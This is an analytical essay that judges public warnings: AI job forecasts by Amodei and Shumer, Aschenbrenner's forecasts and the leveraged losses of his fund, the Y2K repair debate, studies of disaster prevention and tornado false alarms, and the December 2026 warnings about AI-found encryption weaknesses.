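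Watson took part in the 1966 commission's discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them. Anthropic can't do the same with a framework that is entirely about AI, but a legislature could leave AI companies out of decisions about who pays.

Amodei replies that silence would be worse. Anthropic knows how millions of people use its models and what its next models can do. If it expected mass job losses and said nothing, workers and governments would lose time to prepare. Buttigieg gave a similar warning and sells no AI, so a commercial motive can't explain every warning. But a mistaken warning also does harm. A medical student who believed Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists would have avoided a profession that still needed people.

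The case for speaking out is therefore strongest when a company publishes something that others can check. Korinek and colleagues published their equations and an online version of their model in which anyone can change the assumptions. Amodei published no calculation for his figure of 10 to 20 percent, so until 2030 his listeners can judge it only by how much they trust him.

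## Essays that tell readers to buy, use or invest in AI now

On 9 February 2026, Matt Shumer published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that repeated Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs and told office workers what to do about it. Losey (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think*, reports that it had more than 80 million views within days. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read all 5,000 words.

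Shumer runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite. He wrote for friends and relatives outside the technology industry and wanted them to pay for AI tools and practise using them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had published a much longer warning in June 2024, started a hedge fund and invested other people's money based on his forecast. Both men stood to gain if people believed them, and critics often treated that as a reason to think they were wrong.

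### Shumer's evidence

Shumer (2026) draws most of his evidence from his own work. In the version of his essay that Fortune published, *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided*, he describes telling a model in plain English what app he wants and leaving his computer for four hours. He says the model writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes any problems it finds, and that the result is "usually perfect".

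He expects the same to happen in law, finance, medicine, accounting and other office work. He says many people in the industry think Amodei's forecast is too conservative. He also says AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, though the effects would take longer to spread.

Shumer was right that coding models had suddenly improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come out on 5 February, according to Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the developer Max Woolf, who kept trying to break such models with tasks that would have taken him months, but they kept succeeding. Woolf dated the jump to Opus 4.5, a slightly earlier model.

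"Usually perfect" was an exaggeration, at least for other users. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, by a business teacher, calls Claude's coding tool hugely valuable but reports that it made three basic mistakes in one day. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, quotes a skilled programmer who could now give a model a description, leave it to work, and "sometimes" get the right answer.

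Marcus also objects to how Shumer used METR's measurements. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Shumer's longer text extended the trend in these estimates to predict that AI would work independently for days within a year and for months within three. A 50% chance is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If a project needs three such tasks in a row and no one corrects the mistakes, all three will succeed only one time in eight.

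METR published results for both new models eleven days after the essay. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours, more than double the previous record of 6.6, while GPT-5.3-Codex reached 6.5, no better than OpenAI's previous model. So the trend was real, but only one of the two new models continued it. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but thought Shumer had removed the context.

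In the ten months since, programming has changed much as Shumer predicted. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu describes using AI to build a program that searches text for patterns. This took minutes of human attention, where previously it would probably have cost over a million dollars in expert labour. Other office work has changed much less, and the overall effect on employment was still small in late 2026. The business teacher had argued that this was likely because a computer can test code by running it but can't tell whether a contract suits a client, and because firms need someone to accept liability before they let AI replace a person.

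### Whether his advice is worth taking

Shumer tells readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT and to spend an hour a day trying it on real work. Some of his critics agree, including the business teacher, who calls the subscription the best professional investment available.

The subscription is easy to justify by the weather forecasters' rule. Suppose that skill with AI would spare an office worker a spell of unemployment costing $30,000. Six months of subscription costs $120, so it is worth buying if the chance of needing the skill is above 0.4 percent. Practicing for an hour a day over those six months adds about $5,460 if the worker's time is worth $30 an hour, which raises the threshold to 19 percent. Practice that speeds up the worker's current work would recover some of that cost.

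However, Shumer's own forecast makes the $30,000 saving less likely. He writes that whatever people retrain for, AI is "improving at that too", so skill with AI would protect a job only for a while. He also promises that early users will be the most valuable people in the room, but admits the advantage will disappear once everyone catches up. His tens of millions of readers can't all be early, and he asks them to share the essay, which would spread the advantage more thinly. His more ordinary advice, to build up savings and be careful about debts that assume a steady income, would help in any recession, no matter how many other people followed it.

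### The comparison with February 2020

Shumer opens by asking readers to recall February 2020, when a person stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric, and how the whole world had changed three weeks later. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase, but of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

By late February 2020, officials had publicly warned about Covid. China had locked down Wuhan on 23 January, and the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency a week later. On 23 February, Italy sealed off eleven towns with about 50,000 inhabitants. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that only the timing was uncertain. She said disruption to everyday life might be severe, and she had told her own children to prepare for it.

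Some people acted. San Francisco declared a local emergency on the day of Messonnier's warning, and American share prices fell by more than a tenth that week. But on 29 February Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, said people did not yet need to change their daily habits, though he added that this could change. Most Americans changed their habits in mid-March.

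Some online communities remember having been early, especially the rationalists, who gather on the forum LessWrong and try to reason carefully about evidence. A few rationalists were early, including Matthew Barnett, who warned on 27 January that the outbreak could become a severe pandemic. He was writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many rationalists also use. But the community's best-known call to prepare, Jacob Falkovich's "Seeing the Smoke", came out at the end of February, after Messonnier had spoken. Falkovich used the same experiment as Yudkowsky to argue that people should not wait for others to look worried. Anyone who followed his advice had a useful head start of about two weeks on most Americans, but so did anyone who had listened to the CDC.

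Expert forecasters did poorly. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that on 20 February superforecasters had given only a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases worldwide a month later, and the count passed 200,000 by then.

| | Covid in February 2020 | AI in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | Italy's confirmed cases rose from about 20 to over 1,100 in eight days, partly because of more testing | METR's record for the length of task more than doubled with one model |
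| Ridicule | The news site Recode called the technology industry "terrified" after a16z asked visitors not to shake hands | Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" |
| What people could count | Cases and deaths, which were the harm itself | Test results, which measure ability |
| What the spread depended on | Contact between people | Firms choosing to buy AI and reorganise around it |
| Precautions | Avoiding crowds, working from home, stocking up | Savings and practice, with unknown benefit |

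The comparison holds for the first two rows and fails for the other three. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, argues that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI's spread depends on markets, regulations, purchasing departments and liability rules. This contrast is a little too simple, since lockdowns did slow the virus and an accountant has no say in whether a rival firm buys AI. But it explains the difference in speed. Schools across the United States closed within a month of Messonnier's warning, while most offices were still working in much the same way ten months after Shumer's.

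The precautions differ too. A cupboard of food was sure to be useful in a Covid lockdown, even though people didn't know everything about protecting themselves from the virus. The US surgeon general told them on 29 February to stop buying masks, and officials reversed that advice in April. By contrast, Shumer himself expects today's AI models to be obsolete within a year and the ways people work with them to need rebuilding.

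He also chose a case in which the early warnings turned out to be right. In 1976, by contrast, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Sceptics ridicule correct and incorrect warnings alike, so ridicule is very weak evidence that a warning is correct.

### Profiting from a claim and being wrong about it

Many critics accepted Shumer's starting point. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could complete complex tasks at record speed but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, attacked the essay's assumptions in the magazine that had published it a day earlier.

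Zitron (2026) said in *Monologue*, an episode of his podcast, that people like Shumer mislead the public to sell AI software. He also made an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's motives and can be checked against OpenAI's own description. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself", because early versions helped to debug its training. Zitron replied that OpenAI had merely used a coding tool to test code, and that Shumer was wrong to suggest that software was designing itself. That reply was fair in February, when people still ran the process. But METR's November finding that AI had caused most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research suggests that Shumer was right about where AI development was heading.

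A profit motive reduces how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. A disinterested expert would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing the expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 percent.

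If a reader thinks a claim is 20 percent likely to be true, a seller's warning should raise that estimate to only 27 percent if the seller would issue it 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false. If the seller would say the same thing in either case, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely. The estimate should fall only for some further reason, for example if the seller could easily have shown good evidence and did not.

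Woolf's tests, METR's measurements and the results that Luu describes support Shumer's report about programming, and Luu has no particular financial interest in AI companies. Shumer's forecast about office work in general has little support except a forecast from Amodei, who also sells AI. The objection to Shumer's motives therefore weakens his forecast much more than it weakens his report about programming.

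Shumer's record is a better reason than his income to doubt what he says a model can do. In September 2024 he announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's top open-source model. Malik (2026), in *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, recalls that independent researchers could not reproduce its results and that the model appeared to be a wrapper around Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised and said he "got ahead of himself". According to Zitron, he also failed to disclose that he had invested in the company that supplied the training data.

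The same standard applies to the critics. Malik, a veteran technology writer, observes that Shumer's opponents are also selling something, such as a book, a newsletter or a reputation. Zitron runs a public relations firm and has a large audience for his anger about AI. Luu notes that Zitron was still saying in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". None of this makes Zitron wrong about Reflection 70B. Malik's conclusion that "nobody knows anything" goes too far, because some claims about AI have evidence that doesn't depend on who is selling what.

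### *Situational Awareness* and its fund

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him. He thought only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. The Free Press quotes his prediction that by 2025 or 2026 machines would "outpace many college graduates". He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He supported this and wanted much tighter protection for the companies' secrets.

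Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology did very well. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article that lists several successes: spending on AI infrastructure to rival the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. In May 2026, Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that eight predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, but eight others had failed, including a voluntary merger of AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress and tighter export controls. Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE", and Dubach reports that in November 2025 the Trump administration authorised 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

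Dubach chose which predictions to score, and a government project could still begin in 2027 or 2028. Even so, the failed predictions matter more for Aschenbrenner's policy than for his investments, because a government-led project depends on the government behaving roughly as he expected, while shareholders in data centres only need someone to build them.

His fund, also called Situational Awareness, had its first sale in November 2024. kiankyars (2026) lists Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, among its first backers. It had grown to $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025). Reports of its size before it nearly collapsed in July 2026 range from more than $20 billion to $45 billion. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (19 November 2026)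 gives the latest figure, more than $10 billion.

Investing on a forecast is good evidence that the forecaster believes it. Residual Research says Aschenbrenner reportedly put nearly all his own wealth into the fund, so he would lose a lot of money if he were wrong. But he also gains when other people adopt his view, even if it is wrong, as long as he sells in time. The fund held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, where his wife is chief of staff to Amodei, so he praises the company as a part-owner.

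The returns of Aschenbrenner's fund are a better test of his claims than his sincerity is. The fund gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026 by Varun's figures, after three strong quarters in 2025. He evidently foresaw the demand for chips and data centres better than most investors. But the fund's profits hardly test whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028, as he now expects, or whether a government should build it.

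Losses are equally hard to interpret, because a forecaster can be right about AI and still bet too much. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). With three borrowed dollars it would hold four dollars of shares, so a 25 percent fall would wipe out its own money. In July, memory-chip shares fell by about 30 percent. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund had to sell, and its sales pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought most of the publicly traded shares the fund held for more than 10 percent below the market price.

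The investor Cliff Asness told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a chance *p* of winning, that size is a share 2*p* − 1 of one's money. With a 60 percent chance, the right stake is 20 percent, and the money typically grows by about 2 percent a bet. An investor who mistakes that chance for 80 percent will stake 60 percent and typically lose about 8 percent a bet, even though each bet is favourable.

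Timing matters as much as size. The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. An investor with $100 in the fund in January therefore had about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June, after hearing how well the fund was doing, would have had $35 at the end of September.

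Aschenbrenner has become more cautious about risk but no less confident about AI. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that his fund has stopped borrowing and is not accepting new investors for now. In the letter, Aschenbrenner predicts that most of today's companies will lose their value on the way to superintelligence. He expects this to happen even to Nvidia, the stock that people worried about AI usually recommend.

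## The year 2000 computer bug

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing the year 2000 bug, or Y2K, a fault that could make computers go wrong on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had always been small. People who warned about Y2K knew the exact date, and computer owners could test in advance whether their machines would fail, whereas Shumer and Aschenbrenner had to guess when AI would transform the economy.

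### The fault and the test for it

Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. They expected owners to replace the machines long before the century ended, according to the US Senate committee report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), but many of the programs stayed in use.

Suppose a pension program calculates ages by subtracting two-digit years. In 1999, it calculates the age of a woman born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64. In 2000, it gets 00 − 35 = −35, and it might then stop her pension, print nonsense or crash.

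Programmers could repair this by storing all four digits. A quicker method, called windowing, was to add a rule that, for example, years from 00 to 29 belonged to the 2000s and the rest to the 1900s. But systems that exchanged dates had to use the same dividing year. If one system divided the centuries at 30 and another at 40, the first would treat 35 as 1935 and the second would treat it as 2035.

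An engineer could test a system by setting its clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watching what happened. The US Navy rehearsed the date change during battle group operations. Some failures would also come before 2000, because programs that handle budgets or expiry dates process future dates. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to happen during 1999. The hardest systems to check were the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical devices, because at first nobody knew which of them used dates.

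### How the warning reached governments

*The Y2K scare* (2005), by the Australian economist John Quiggin, recounts that people interested in computers had talked about the bug since the 1980s, but politicians paid little attention until the late 1990s. According to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a congressional study and urged President Clinton to put someone in charge of the federal repairs. Clinton created a council for this in February 1998, led by John Koskinen, and the Senate set up its special committee two months later. The committee believed that its 35 hearings and hundreds of letters to companies and agencies helped move the problem from technicians to top managers.

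The managers first had to find out what they owned. The US Department of Defense didn't know how many critical systems it had. In Britain, each government department was responsible for its own repairs, and together they had to check more than 300,000 critical systems, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000).

Companies had a reason to keep quiet about the faults they found, because customers might sue. In October 1998 Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about the bug in good faith. Another law in July 1999 discouraged frivolous lawsuits. The financial regulator also reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules covered what they told investors about the bug.

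Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the subject in December 1998, and Koskinen recalled that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. Six months later more than 170 countries took part, and nearly all had begun serious work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded, sent them bulletins about every ten days.

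Sharing information and tools made the repairs far cheaper. In 1996 the estimated cost was $1 to $2 per line of mainframe code, and people expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and fixing the faults. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would cost $9,000, compared with at least $300,000 at the 1996 estimate.

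Nobody agreed on how to count the total cost. The Senate committee collected most of the estimates below, and the one for private organisations comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | About $100 billion |
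| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Organisations spent part of this money on new computers and software they would have needed soon anyway. Some also saved money by finding systems they could do without. One region of the British customs service cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 percent.

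### The case that the repairs were necessary

Defenders of the spending cite the faults engineers found. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. It reported that 35 percent needed fixing and 18 percent needed major work, and it spent about £150 million. The tax office spent £30 million, and officials thought a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. By the weather forecasters' rule, those repairs were worth making if the chance of such a failure was above 10 percent.

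Defenders also cite the failures that still happened. The Senate committee listed hundreds, though it could not verify each one or be sure that the bug had caused it:

- A ground station for American spy satellites failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time.
- Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January.
- A bank's fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day.
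- Some shops that had not installed a free software upgrade charged customers' cards twice.

Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that the press had underreported trouble abroad because many people were too embarrassed to talk about it, according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

This evidence shows that the fault was real and widespread. It doesn't show how much harm the unrepaired systems would have done, because a system that "needed fixing" might only have printed the wrong date. The repairs also caused failures. A telephone company in Milwaukee updated its software for the year 2000 and filled the government pages of its directory with errors.

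### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems, and he would have repaired in advance the few systems that an organisation could not run without even briefly. For everything else he would have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear. His view is not based only on hindsight, because he argued in the Australian press in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He relies on three comparisons.

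He compares countries that prepared thoroughly with countries that did not. Italy's official body for the bug first met in February 1999. A British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the US and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Italy had no serious trouble. It was a rich country with many computers, so the comparison still applies if only such countries were in danger. But it doesn't separate the effect of Italy's own efforts from the help it got from work done by others. The Senate committee thought that late starters had done more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and knowledge from the countries that had started first. Multinational companies had repaired their own plants abroad. Some organisations turned their clocks back, and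 others put extra staff on standby.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied to critics that national costs were roughly proportional to dependence on computers, citing an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country. But even after this adjustment, the index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, a 159-fold difference. Countries that started late had lower costs, which explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

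Quiggin asks why Australia didn't copy Italy if borrowing other people's work was so effective. This is a very good question for ordinary systems, because the cost per line of code fell so far. But somebody had to build the tools and find out which devices were safe, and a country that waited for others was taking a risk with its critical systems.

Small businesses allow a comparison within one country, between prepared and unprepared firms with the same laws, electricity and telephone networks. Many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States had done little to prepare, and few reported problems. However, large firms had older and more complicated software than small ones. Small firms also relied on banks and power companies that had made repairs, and had no reason to report a fault that they fixed in an hour. In surveys before the new year, over 70 percent of companies said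 they had already had failures because of the bug, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin reasonably concludes that fix on failure had worked for most of those firms.

Quiggin's last comparison is between 1999 and 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he complains that officials never answered this simple objection and relied on anecdotes and on consultants with an interest in the result. If Gartner was right that 35 percent of failures would come in 1999, about 1.9 times as many would come later. No critical failures had been reported in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

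That estimate is a little too confident. If three independent critical failures had been expected in 1999, the chance of seeing none would still have been *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent. So the evidence was compatible with up to about six critical failures in 2000, still far from the collapse of society. The comparison holds the organisation constant, but a new financial year tests accounting software, not the controls of a power station. Repairs that people had already made also prevented some failures in 1999.

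The forecasts for embedded chips, the processors built into other equipment, were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000. The most frightening predictions, of long power cuts and failing water supplies, depended heavily on these chips failing. The Senate committee still judged all the spending necessary, because the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999 made the danger look too great to do less. That reasoning supports the early spending decisions better than the later ones.

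The year 2000 warning was right about old financial and administrative software but wrong about most embedded chips. Repairing the critical systems was sensible. Much of the other spending was probably wasted, but nobody knows how much.

### Why success and false alarm look alike

A quiet New Year's Day in a country that had repaired its computers was almost no evidence about the original danger. Suppose someone thought in 1998 that the bug was equally likely to be serious or trivial. If it was serious, thorough repairs would give a 95 percent chance of a quiet day, and if it was trivial the day would be quiet anyway. Seeing a quiet day should lower the probability that the bug was serious only from 50 to about 49 percent. But suppose a similar country made no repairs, and a serious bug would have left it only a 20 percent chance of a quiet day. A quiet day there should lower the probability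 to

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 percent.

This is why Quiggin looks for places that did little, and why defenders reply that those places had more help than he allows.

Engineers could have produced much better evidence at the time. They could have kept unrepaired copies of a random sample of ordinary systems, moved their clocks forward, and recorded what failed, what damage it would have done and how long the repair took. Scaling up those results would have given a fair estimate of the loss avoided. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion (Quiggin suspects this is too high), and its government published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits.

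Few of the people involved wanted such a comparison. A manager who proposed fix on failure would get little credit for saving money and a lot of blame, perhaps in court, if something broke, while one who repaired everything could take a quiet New Year as proof of success. Quiggin observes in *Y2K*, written 25 years later, that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

### Whether voters reward prevention

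If nobody can see what prevention achieved, politicians may get little credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra tested this by comparing federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

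They also estimated that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending cost $6.7 million over two four-year election cycles and reduced disaster damage by $49.4 million in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, since flood defences last for years. Even so, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

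The $15 figure is imprecise because it includes the $7.37, whose statistical margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project funded would probably save less. But even the bottom of the margin of error is a good return.

The main reason for the voters' behaviour may not be that prevention is invisible. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and not relief that paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris, although anyone could see the result.

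Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on it, even when this meant higher taxes or less relief. The respondents were not chosen at random, but election results are consistent with the surveys, since ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters rarely hear about preparedness spending, and they cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. So people may support prevention when asked about it and still fail to notice which politicians funded it.

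### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

Another fear is that people who prepare for a disaster that never comes will ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith had to assume how strong this effect was when they analysed the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Tornado warnings offer some real evidence, because about 75 percent of American ones are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

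In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so they could not confirm that people had ignored them.

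Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a warning. The actual rate of false alarms in a county helped predict whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If people ignore warnings because they remember earlier false ones, the rate should have predicted both.

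In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States. They found that neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. But the counties may have been too similar to reveal an effect. On average, about 87 percent of their warnings had been false, and nearly a third of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years was false.

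Frequent false alarms may therefore lead to more deaths, but the evidence is mixed. Forecasters who wait until they are surer will also raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes. These studies concern repeated warnings of one danger from one agency, so they are weak evidence about whether a single uneventful New Year's Day made anyone less willing to prepare for other dangers.

### What made the warning usable

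A manager who heard about the year 2000 bug in 1998 could find out what the fault was, when it would matter, how to test for it and who had to repair each system, whereas someone who hears only that AI is underhyped learns none of these things.

More specific claims about AI offer some of the detail that warnings about the year 2000 bug had. *AI 2027* gives dates, but they are forecasts and have been revised as evidence came in. Benchmarks test what a model can do, but a hospital can't learn from a high mathematics score which of its systems is in danger. When one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet, the company had a definite fault to fix and the authority to fix it. The advice in late 2026 to change encryption standards also names particular systems to replace.

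Some dangers from AI can't have all these features. Nobody can set a clock forward to see how next year's models will behave, and no single organisation is responsible for mass unemployment. The year 2000 bug also stayed the same while programmers worked on it, whereas AI models keep changing. Requiring a named fault and a fixed date before acting would rule out preparing for such dangers.

Even a specific warning can lead to waste if nobody measures the harm. The clock test showed whether a system would fail, but organisations often repaired it without asking how bad the failure would be. A hospital that tests its defences against AI-assisted hacking should therefore record whether the attackers get in, which services would stop, how long staff could manage without them and what it would cost to restore them.

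## Warnings about encryption in late 2026

In the first week of December 2026, US officials and AI companies urged organisations to quickly replace much of the encryption that protects the internet, because AI had found weaknesses in some of it. They did not say which encryption was weak or how. Unlike computer owners preparing for the Y2K bug, people who heard these warnings could not test for the problem themselves, and had to rely on the few who had seen the evidence when deciding how fast to act.

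### What public-key encryption protects

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. If the sender and the receiver use the same key, they first need a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each user a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which only the user has. A browser and a bank that have never been in contact can use such keys to agree on a secret even if someone is listening. The owner of a private key can also sign a payment or a software update, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and power grids, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

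Public-key cryptography is safe only while nobody can work out a private key from the public one. In RSA, an older system, that would mean finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements that run on ordinary computers and should resist quantum ones. The main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

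### The published results on lattices

Anthropic had already published weaknesses that its models found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described one in HAWK, a proposed signature system, and another in a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

On 16 November Anthropic gave a set of results on lattices to several outside cryptographers, who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). On 30 November Anthropic published the results, and CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result was a new quantum attack on some of the lattice problems related to the NIST standards. Using it against the standards themselves would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach.

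The result matters more for the long term, because designers normally strengthen encryption by using larger keys, and the panel concluded that larger lattice keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than people had believed. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether this would make the standards easier to break. The panel considered other results in the collection good news because they strengthened the case for lattices with less internal structure.

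CIRG advised organisations to continue the switch and choose the highest security level each application could support. It also wanted systems designed so that their owners could quickly replace one method with another. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) that the results did not break lattice cryptography.

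### The warnings about encryption now in use

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other US bodies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster switch.

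It was unclear at first whether the NSA meant the lattice results. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists the next day that the NSA meant a separate discovery about algorithms in use. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), he called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

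On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the dates of the discoveries.

| | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current encryption |
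| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 30 November | 2 and 5 December |
| What they concern | The kind of mathematics behind the new standards | Some of the encryption that people use now |
| Evidence | Published | Withheld |
| Outside assessment | CIRG and anyone else who wants to check | US agencies and the NCSC |
| Danger at present | None in practice | Not immediate, according to the companies and officials |

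Someone who confuses the two might think AI has broken the new standards and so keep the old encryption, which the panel, the NSA and the companies all advise moving away from.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the statement seems to cover only the published lattice work. Two days after NIST's statement, the companies said the unpublished weaknesses did not affect the new standards either.

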